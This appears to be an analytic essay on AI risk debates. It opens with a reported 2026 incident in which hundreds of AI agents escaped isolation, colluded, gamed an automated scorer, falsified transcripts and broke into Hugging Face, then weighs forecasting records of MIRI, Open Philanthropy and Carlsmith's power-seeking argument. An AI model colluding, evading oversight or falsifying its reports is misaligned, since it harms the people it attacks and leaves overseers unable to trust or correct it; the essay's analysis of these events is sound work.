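The agents' behavior surprised even people who study them for a living. Cotra (2026) helped METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack, and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, but 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board in less than a week.

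Cotra had also thought that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but most were looking for information about the automated scorer so they could find better ways to fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn something. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done.

Cotra judges that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is an impression, because there is no agreed scale for measuring that distance. Her list of errors is better evidence. She already took the possibility of takeover seriously and still expected something much milder.

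### How each side read the incidents

MIRI's writers have argued for years that capable AI systems would tend to gather resources and evade control, whatever their final goals. In September 2026, on the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and colleagues reviewed the year and emphasized the incidents in which swarms of agents had coordinated to cheat, acquire resources and get internet access. They endorsed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of a series of secret AI "civilizations", and complained that OpenAI had at first been only partly open about what happened.

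The events partly fit MIRI's argument. The agents acquired access that nobody had given them and falsified records. But they did so to score well on a test, while MIRI's argument concerns a superintelligence with lasting goals that conflict with human survival.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of MIRI's concern, goes further in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He called the events "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had considered possible. He too was surprised, in his case by how closely the events matched the warnings.

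How much credit the predictions deserve depends on what the people who made them would have concluded if nothing had happened. Suppose that an incident of this kind by the end of 2026 had a 60 percent chance if MIRI is right about superintelligence, and a 30 percent chance if it is wrong. The incident then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and someone who gave MIRI's view a 10 percent chance should move to about 18 percent. Anyone who accepts that increase must also accept that, if no incident had occurred by then, the ratio would have been 40/70, or 0.57, and the estimate should have fallen to 6 percent.

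Part of the case for alarm is Nick Bostrom's prediction that AI systems would become easier to direct as they improved, until they were strong enough to seize power. Anyone who takes no reassurance from weaker systems behaving well can't also treat their bad behaviour as strong confirmation of the danger. The incidents would have a definite likelihood ratio only if the parties had written down probabilities beforehand, and general warnings don't include any.

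In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI systems in *Import AI 431* as something people could neither fully explain nor predict, and called this "inherently very scary" (Clark, 2025). That statement is compatible with almost any surprise, so he deserves little credit for it as a forecast. After the attack, he wrote in *Import AI 471* that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines had gone up "a lot", and he singled out how the agents communicated and how selflessly they behaved (Clark, 2026). This reaction is more informative than his earlier warning because it shows that he had thought such behaviour unlikely.

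Gary Marcus also shifted his emphasis. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he wrote that people were not wrong to be concerned, but by the end of August he was more worried about how others were describing the incident. *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints an argument by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth says that agents are software and do not want, feel or sacrifice anything, and that describing them as if they did distracts people from the lax isolation and testing that made the attack possible. Marcus still finds no explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human being, and the incidents do not provide one.

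The journalist Eoin Higgins is more dismissive. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he argues that OpenAI failed to restrict the agents properly, that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators uncritically accepted the industry's story about powerful machines.

Poor restrictions explain why the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack nobody had asked for or why some falsified records. Seth is probably right about consciousness, but that doesn't reduce the danger, because a program that feels nothing can still break into a company. Clark had said in 2025 that his concern did not depend on whether AI systems were sentient.

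The incidents are also evidence about defences and human response, but this evidence does not clearly favour any side. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the break-in, which is the kind of countermeasure LeCun expects. But Cotra's team discovered the falsified records only on the second-to-last day of its investigation, and could not rule out having missed more extensive falsification.

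Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI investigated, announced changes to its testing and monitoring, and gave outside researchers access that the law did not require. Yet Moody reports that the company seems to have known about the wiki incident for months without disclosing it. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. How well these responses work will be better evidence than the fact that people made them. The sceptics' explanation will look stronger if agents stop escaping once companies isolate them properly, and weaker if agents in well-secured environments keep colluding and hiding what they do.

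### Are claims about AI risk unfalsifiable?

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. Several months before the incidents, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accused Yudkowsky and Soares of making such claims. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They treated the MIRI book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom, but objected that it was not filled with the evidence its title had led them to expect. They also argued that developers have so far made each generation of models safer by finding and fixing faults.

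MIRI's defenders reply that its view has been testable against some rival views. Many people once thought that human-level AI was impossible in their lifetimes, or that AI would remain a passive tool. If progress had stalled, or if no company had built agents, MIRI would have looked wrong and these people right. MIRI makes few distinctive predictions only when compared with people who expect the same powerful agents but a good outcome, and their optimism is just as hard to test before superintelligence exists.

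The reply succeeds against anyone who treats "unfalsifiable" as another word for "false", but it doesn't make every untested claim equal. Someone who says that each new generation of models will be easier to control risks being wrong every year. They should get more credit when events fit their claim than someone who finds both good and bad behaviour consistent with doom, and so risks much less.

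This reflects a disagreement about whether we can learn anything about superintelligence from experience with today's systems. MIRI responds to the record of gradual improvement by arguing that developers survived their earlier mistakes and could correct them, but would get no second chance with a system able to take over. A commenter on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that the two situations differ but questions whether the difference matters, pointing out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

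One weakness of the analogy is that an AI system might behave well while people can correct it and badly once they can't, whereas a machine does not change its behavior because it detects that it is in Australia. Researchers can partly test for this without building a superintelligence, by comparing how a system behaves when it has reason to think someone is checking with how it behaves when it does not. The falsified transcripts are a first, crude result of this kind, because the agents produced them to deceive a checker. If more capable systems behaved the same way whether or not they expected a check, that would be real evidence against MIRI, though MIRI could still object that no test reproduces a genuine chance to take over.

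### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

In June 2025, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong who writes as Valentine proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same as it did in 2025. Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically" and asked readers to help.

Several replied that the date was too early. One wrote that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and that few of them expected anything terrible by 2028. If so, reaching 2028 without a catastrophe would hardly count against them, just as five years without one hardly count against a 2 percent risk. Another preferred 2032 or 2034, because he expected growth in computing power to slow substantially around 2030 if AI had not transformed the world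 by then. After that, further delay would be harder to reconcile with short timelines. Valentine wanted more of the predictions to be testable sooner, and worried about the suffering and wasted talent if people waited a decade to find out that they were wrong.

The objection about dates is weaker now than it was in 2025. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast gives a 35 to 65 percent probability that AI will not outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A sceptic would perhaps put it at 95 percent. If AI does not reach that level by then, the likelihood ratio would be between 0.37 and 0.68, enough to lower confidence in the group's timelines noticeably. The same outcome would be much weaker evidence about MIRI's claim, which sets no date.

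Valentine's condition may also go unmet for reasons that have little to do with doom. After a year in which AI agents attacked a company without being asked to, the situation in 2028 is unlikely to feel as it did in June 2025, even if nobody is closer to knowing whether superintelligence would kill everyone. A more useful commitment would be for each organization to publish, before the date arrives, the probability it gives to specific observations, such as agents colluding in a well-secured environment.

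## Who was right in the past, MIRI or Open Philanthropy?

The AI Futures Project published dated predictions and then graded them. Most organizations have never done this, so people who argue about their records have to piece them together from old reports, remarks and memories. In December 2025, people argued about the records of MIRI and Open Philanthropy, which had both worked on AI risk for years before the public took an interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI was right that Open Philanthropy's best-known timeline was too long. There is much weaker evidence that this timeline governed the foundation's grants. Yudkowsky's own forecasts are too few and too vague to show that he did far better.

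### Yudkowsky's charge

Open Philanthropy greatly influenced who could work on AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), put its resources at $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. Many of its staff belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford of holding bad timelines and risk estimates, letting them control funding, and promoting them over saner views. He gave two examples. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation, put the median date for AGI about 30 years away. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5 percent by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that these reports represented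 the foundation's view and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on them.

He said that to change his mind he would need evidence that, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had real power over substantial funding, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. Neither tolerance of internal debate nor public concessions that AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036 would count. He compared such concessions to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10 percent chance that it will sink within a week, just as others are starting to listen to the person shouting about lifeboats.

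### How Cotra reached her date

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20 to 30 percent a year. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the techniques of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology. The lowest started from the computation one human brain performs as it learns, and gave a central estimate of about 10²⁸ operations. The highest started from the computation of every animal brain over the course of evolution, and gave about 10⁴¹.

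She then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, and that larger budgets and cheaper chips would raise the amount a developer could afford. Transformative AI becomes possible in the year when a developer can afford the required amount. After weighting the comparisons, she gave it a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

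Alexander reviewed the forecast again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with predicting the current boom and being right in most of her disputes with critics at the time, but says a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". One problem was that she assumed slower algorithmic progress than the main study she used, which had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved every 16 months, faster than any of her assumed rates.

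Kokotajlo changed the inputs he disagreed with in Ajeya Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030, compared with her 2052. Yudkowsky took this as proof that forecasters start with an intuition and then look for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Since the same model can produce both dates, the accuracy of either one would be weak evidence about the model itself.

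Cotra's views have changed a lot since the report, and she had already shortened her timeline within two years of it. In *AI Timelines*, a later exchange with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, her median for when AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, compared with Kokotajlo's 4 and Erdil's 40. By November 2026, she was writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her revisions are good evidence that the 2020 median was too long.

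### Whose view was Open Philanthropy's?

Yudkowsky posted his charge, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and people who had worked at or near Open Philanthropy answered on both. On LessWrong, a researcher whose former lab Open Philanthropy had funded conceded part of the case. The researcher wrote that a median of about 30 years and a risk of about 10 percent were a reasonable summary of what Open Philanthropy believed around 2020, although the summary left out a lot of detail.

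The same researcher denied that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical work. Funders and scientists almost always prefer to plan for AI that arrives early and is dangerous, because they have more influence over what happens then. The funder's staff had even refused to tell the researcher's lab what they believed, so that grantees wouldn't tailor their views to match.

The best written evidence is a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. He added that this belief was important to ranking AI risk as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to, though it would probably have remained a focus anyway. He wrote this nine years before the dispute, so he could not have shaped it to answer Yudkowsky. The statement suggests that the chance of early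 transformative AI, rather than the median date, drove the decision to spend.

Another commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. The commenter cited the 2016 statement as evidence about timelines but admitted to giving none about risk. A list of grants with the reasons for each would have been much better evidence for either side.

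Karnofsky replies in the fuller copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. In 2021 he put transformative AI at 50 percent by 2060, later than Cotra's median, and at 10 percent or more by 2036. He now gives it more than 50 percent by about 2031, and accepts that his old timeline may have been a bad one, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he argues that a bad prediction doesn't imply a bad decision, since a trader can decide well whether to buy a stock, and how to hedge, without a careful forecast of its price. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He also thinks that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and faster spending.

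Karnofsky wrote in August 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10 percent or over 90 percent. Commenters at first dated this remark to December, after ChatGPT, but then traced it to the original post and found that it met Yudkowsky's deadline. Yudkowsky answered that such a statement is no help on a sinking ship. Still, Karnofsky was in charge of the money, and he had publicly rejected estimates under 10 percent, which would include Carlsmith's 5 percent.

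The charge against Oxford holds up least well. In a comment on Yudkowsky's EA Forum post, the philosopher Toby Ord reported an exercise he ran in 2017 with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people gave median dates for AGI of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, which was 17 years away at the time. Their average is about 2041, so even a small group's view depends on how its members' answers are combined. Ord's own risk estimate, though, was 10 percent, which Yudkowsky considers far too low. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky named as typical of the Oxford group, said that his own timeline had been wrong but that he did not speak for the others.

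MacAskill also remembered that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which about two people close to the foundation said they took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that publicity would attract people to AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. If this account is accurate, it hurts both sides, because influential people did hold the views that Yudkowsky says had no power, but their secrecy prevented those views from gaining public credibility from the foundation's reputation.

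### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky did not accept that planning for early AI answered his criticism. He argued that when a funder tells researchers it mostly expects AI to be distant and survivable, but will pay for papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. The commenter who had cited the 2016 statement asked whether the evidence about funding had really been a crux. Yudkowsky had said he would change his mind if people with other views had influenced funding. When he was shown some evidence that they had, he objected to the quality of the research instead. That objection may be fair, but it is a different one, and a list of grants aimed at short timelines could not answer it.

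He also thought that grantees knew "implicitly where their bread is buttered". As evidence, he claimed that a funder could hire superforecasters and get back a forecast of a 1 percent chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. This example does not fit the facts well, because no Open Philanthropy grant paid specifically for the XPT, the tournament in which superforecasters made that forecast. The foundation did recommend $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute's later work, two months after the tournament ended.

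The superforecasters' predictions were also much lower than those of the foundation they were supposedly trying to please. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that developers would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050. Forecasters who wanted to flatter Open Philanthropy would have given higher numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that the foundation might secretly have wanted others to disagree with it by predicting longer timelines, and pointed to a contest in which, he said, all of its prize money went to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. A commenter replied that it was equally plausible that the foundation wanted more extreme forecasts, to make its own look moderate. Yudkowsky eventually conceded that the superforecasters might simply have been bad at forecasting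 AI.

Yudkowsky gave his most general answer to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had described the reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest, but thought they failed to see how hard it is to form beliefs about timelines that do not just suit one's funders and friends. MIRI faces the same difficulty, because its supporters also have beliefs they would like confirmed.

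### Garfinkel's list

Three years earlier, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's record and worried that people trusted it too much. He was responding to Yudkowsky's growing public certainty that AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

He lists two predictions that failed outright. Yudkowsky forecast in 1999, when he was about 20, that nanotechnology would bring doom by 2010, a belief that helped motivate the founding of the institute that became MIRI. In 2001 he estimated that his small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, although he called this only a guess.

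Other items on the list are disputed. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected that a small team in a basement, with a few deep insights and little computing power, would build an AI that would then rewrite itself. Developers have instead needed enormous computing power and data. But AI has begun to speed up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, so part of what Yudkowsky described may be happening in very large data centres. Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky overrated the early arguments for AI risk, including one that derives an AI's likely behaviour from theorems about rational choice. Yudkowsky still accepts much of that reasoning, so counting it as a failed prediction assumes that Garfinkel is right.

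Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the selection was fair because many people already thought highly of Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. Critics objected that the clearest failures were decades old and that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work. But a disowned prediction is still part of a track record, and disowning it is a reason for more trust only if the person can explain what went wrong and has since changed their methods. Garfinkel could not find an explanation from Yudkowsky of what his early forecasting errors had taught him about AI timelines.

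A more serious objection was that anyone who breaks new ground makes some bad predictions. Most people have no list of embarrassing failures because they never made large claims, so counting failures favors people who say little. Garfinkel answered that readers should separate Yudkowsky's originality from the weight his probabilities deserve. He accepted that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker but doubted that his probabilities deserve unusual weight. A funder might read everything Yudkowsky writes to find dangers that others have missed, and still ignore his 99 percent estimate.

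The critic replied that exact probabilities matter less than they seem to. Suppose a research programme is valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's claims are true. He gives them 90 percent, while everyone else gives them 10. A funder could assume that he is twice as confident as he should be, cut his figure to 45 percent, and give it 30 percent of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

That is about double the 10 percent the funder would use if it ignored Yudkowsky, and in a field this uncertain, a factor of two seldom decides a grant. Another commenter gave a case in which the probability matters much more. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one case in 10,000. At 50 percent, it helps in half of them, which makes the same work 5,000 times as valuable. Yudkowsky's calibration therefore matters much more to a funder dividing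 money between AI and pandemics than to one choosing between AI research projects.

Garfinkel later wrote, in reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

### The bet, the kindergarten remark and 2037

Yudkowsky has avoided publishing a timeline, so people infer one from his passing remarks. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, though he said the bet was not very serious. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he wrote on Twitter that AGI would probably take "surprisingly" long and that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. LessWrong's page for *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quotes the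 remark in full.

A commenter worked out that such a child would start kindergarten in about September 2028, and read "a fair chance" as even odds. That gives Yudkowsky a median of late 2028 for AI killing everyone. Cotra's median of about 2050 was for transformative AI, so the commenter added six years to get a comparable date of 2056 for an AI that could kill all humans and run the economy alone. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky's forecast will have been better if such an AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra's if it arrives later. At the end of 2025, the commenter put the chance of it arriving before 2037 at 55 percent.

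The commenter did not explain how they got 2037, and other reasonable scoring rules give other years. If Yudkowsky's date is 2028 and Cotra's is 2056, the midpoint is 2042. Someone could instead compare waiting times, treating a forecast of 10 years for something that takes 20 as just as bad as a forecast of 40. Counted from 2020, Yudkowsky's wait is 8 years and Cotra's is 36, so the break-even point is √(8 × 36), or about 17 years, which gives 2037. A third rule counts only whether the event happened by the date of the bet.

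| Scoring rule | Yudkowsky does better if the AI arrives before |
|---|---|
| Did it happen by the date of the Caplan bet? | 2030 |
| Ratio of waiting times, counted from 2020 | 2037 |
| Distance in calendar years | 2042 |

Without the extra six years for Cotra, the last two dates become about 2035 and 2039. Current forecasts fall on both sides of these dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. If the AI in question arrived in 2040, Yudkowsky would win by calendar years but lose by waiting times. Erdil does give about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and this year's progress has made arrival before 2037 look more likely than it did to the commenter.

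The choice of event matters as much as the rule. Matthew Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that Cotra had forecast an economic boom, and that 2050 is still a reasonable median for growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. His own median is around 2045. An AI that could kill everyone might exist for years before the economy grew that fast. It might also kill nobody, and Yudkowsky would then lose his bet with Caplan even if he had been right about the technology.

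Yudkowsky objected to the exercise. He said that saying "I don't know" is better than publishing wrong numbers, and that he had told Cotra only that her timeline was too long. The commenter replied that anyone who calls people fools for expecting AGI in 2050, but objects far less to people who expect it within a few years, is implying a forecast. That is partly fair, because Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050, and he can be held to that. He shouldn't be held to 2028, because that date is inferred from a joke and a vague phrase, and he never made so precise a claim.

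Vagueness also limits how much credit he can earn. By definition, Cotra gave a 50 percent chance that AI would arrive before her median date, so even someone certain that it would come sooner would gain a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.5 = 2 from being right. A forecaster who states a number can earn more. Cotra gave AGI roughly a 15 percent chance of arriving before 2036. If a rival had written down 40 percent and AGI came by then, the ratio would be about 2.7. If it did not come, the ratio would be 60/85, or 0.71, and the rival would lose some credit.

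Karnofsky made a similar point in his own defence, saying he knew of very few people who had contradicted his numbers with equally specific ones that now look better. He named Kokotajlo as an exception. One commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* thought it was a mistake to publish an estimate that needs so many caveats, and described leaving a number out of a market report for the same reason. But if organizations withhold their rough estimates, outsiders will only be able to score their jokes and asides.

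### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky did put a number on one question that has since resolved. He gave AI a 16 percent chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who often disagrees with him, gave it 8 percent. AI succeeded, which gives a likelihood ratio of:

16% / 8% = 2

Both men thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16 percent chance, twice the other man's 8 percent. Someone who had thought them equally likely to be the better forecaster of AI progress should now be 67 percent confident in Yudkowsky. Had AI fallen short, that confidence would have dropped from 50 percent to about 48 percent. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take seven independent wins in which the winner had given the outcome twice the probability his rival did.

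The comparison with the superforecasters favors Yudkowsky more, but how much more depends on their actual forecast. He remembered it as 1 percent, while the Forecasting Research Institute's later analysis puts their average at 2.3 percent. A commenter who looked up the original tournament report found that 2025 was the superforecasters' 5th-percentile date, which implies a probability of at least 5 percent.

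| Probability attributed to the superforecasters | Likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour | Confidence in him, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Yudkowsky's recollection) | 16 | 94% |
| 2.3% (the institute's analysis) | 7 | 87% |
| 5% (the commenter's reading) | 3.2 | 76% |

None of this is strong evidence about Open Philanthropy. One commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* used Christiano's 8 percent as a guess at the foundation's view, but Christiano was speaking for himself. Christiano's figure was close to the average among the XPT's domain experts, so Yudkowsky beat informed opinion in general by about a factor of two. This result, like others about the pace of AI progress, hardly bears on the risk estimates.

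### Choosing examples afterwards

Yudkowsky and Garfinkel both built their cases from the statements that later looked most mistaken. Someone could do the same to almost any participant. Hanson, for example, was closer to right than Yudkowsky about the importance of computing power and data, but he also praised Cyc, an attempt to build AI from hand-written facts that now looks like a dead end.

Open Philanthropy published at least three reports that bear on timelines, and Yudkowsky chose Cotra's. Another used general base rates and implied much later dates. A third, by Tom Davidson, modelled how AI would speed up its own development and implied much earlier ones. A critic who judged the foundation by Davidson's report would credit it with foreseeing the acceleration of 2026. Davidson published it two months after ChatGPT, just too late for Yudkowsky's deadline. However, a commenter who had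 worked on the model said the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021.

To avoid this problem, a reviewer could fix the rules before looking at the results, for example by including every timeline that senior staff at either organization published between 2015 and 2022. This rule would yield only a short list for MIRI. It would also exclude Ord's exercise, which he described publicly only in 2025, after its dates had begun to look accurate. People whose private forecasts had begun to look wrong had less reason to mention them.

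No set of rules would let anyone score the risk estimates. A commenter called titotal objected that nobody can call the timelines or the risk estimates bad, because neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened. This objection is too strict about timelines, since Cotra and Karnofsky have both abandoned theirs in response to events, but it is correct about risk. Carlsmith has raised his estimate since his report, but only because he changed his mind, and no event has yet tested his figure or Yudkowsky's.

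## How far can an outsider judge the arguments?

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky have published the reasons for their risk estimates, which a legislator can read now. Outsiders can often find the weak step in an argument and work out how much depends on it. They find it much harder to judge how likely that step is to be true, and even people who have argued about AI risk for months have rarely come to agree on it.

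### Arguments or reputations

How much weight a reputation deserves depends on what earned it. Hinton's scientific prizes and Yudkowsky's early worry about AI don't show that either man can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. With so few checkable predictions, deferring to a famous name often means accepting an argument without reading it. An outsider who reads the argument can accept only part of it, for example by keeping its reasoning about dangerous systems but replacing its timeline.

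Outsiders risk favoring whoever sounds best. *Why They Disagree* found that 76 percent of the 1,943 conclusions it extracted from podcast interviews depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Listeners who unknowingly supply the missing premise will think the argument is more complete than it is. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 against 5.47. A longer argument can sound more thorough, but each extra premise it needs could be false.

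Plausible arguments about AI have also often been wrong. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* presents evidence that Yudkowsky made a "dramatic, seemingly overconfident prediction" at each stage of his career, and he had reasons for each one. Reassuring arguments have done no better. Todd's expectation that AI would be slow to produce new ideas sounded sensible in 2025 but proved wrong within about a year.

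Goldman distinguishes checking an argument's premises from judging how each side handles the other's objections. A legislator who can't check whether training removes an AI system's tendency to seek power can still see whether someone who says it does has an answer to the falsified records in the Hugging Face attack. Written exchanges suit this method better than live debate because readers have time to check whether a reply meets the objection.

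### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to make every premise explicit. Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He asked how likely it is that by 2070 such systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave each step in the argument a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

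| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
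| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He put step 3 at only 40 percent partly because selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. At step 5 he points out that a trillion dollars is about what six Hurricane Katrinas would cost, which is far short of disempowering everyone. He also expected smaller failures to come first and to provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, though he thought competition between developers might undo much of this.

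In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. His note announcing the change gives no new figures for the separate steps, so a reader can't tell which premise he changed his mind about.

A product of six numbers is very sensitive to small changes in all of them. If every step has a 60 percent chance, the result is:

0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%

If every step has a 90 percent chance, it is:

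0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

Someone could also stay close to Carlsmith's estimate at every step and reach a very different conclusion. Adding ten percentage points to each of his first five steps gives a risk of 12 percent, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8 percent. Few people could defend 50 percent over 40 percent for step 3, yet repeated differences of that size produce this gap. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the answer ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

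The steps still help show where people disagree. Open Philanthropy paid for 21 superforecasters to review the argument, as Carlsmith records in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Their median probabilities for the first three steps were 80, 90 and 58 percent, all higher than his. For the last three they gave 25, 5 and 40 percent, all much lower. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build dangerous systems, but were far more confident that people would contain the damage. A policymaker who saw only the totals, 5 percent for Carlsmith and 1 percent for the superforecasters, might have guessed that the superforecasters doubted such systems would be built.

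### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate probabilities this way. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2 percent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied that Trump then had a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

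Yudkowsky describes three errors people make when they estimate an event's probability by dividing it into stages. First, they forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or they assume it without changing their picture of the world enough. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

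Carlsmith avoided the simplest version of the first error, since each of his probabilities assumes the earlier steps have happened. It is harder to tell whether he changed his picture of the world enough to match. In a world that has reached step 5, developers have released systems they couldn't control, and those systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite earlier warnings. Someone living in that world might put the chance of complete failure well above his 40 percent. The superforecasters' 5 percent is even more open to this objection.

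He also admitted that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, systems might seek power even if they lacked one of his three properties. He therefore called his result a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two, an adjustment he described as "especially unprincipled".

To see whether the number of steps had lowered his answer, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises:

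0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 4.6%

This is almost the same as before, but it's a weak test because he already knew the answer from the longer version and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

The superforecasters' answers provide another test. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2 percent, but their overall estimate for the same argument was 1 percent. Some of that gap may arise because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians. In separate questions that didn't use the six steps, the superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4 percent, although over a much longer period. Both comparisons are imperfect, but in each the estimate is higher than the product of the six medians, as Yudkowsky would predict.

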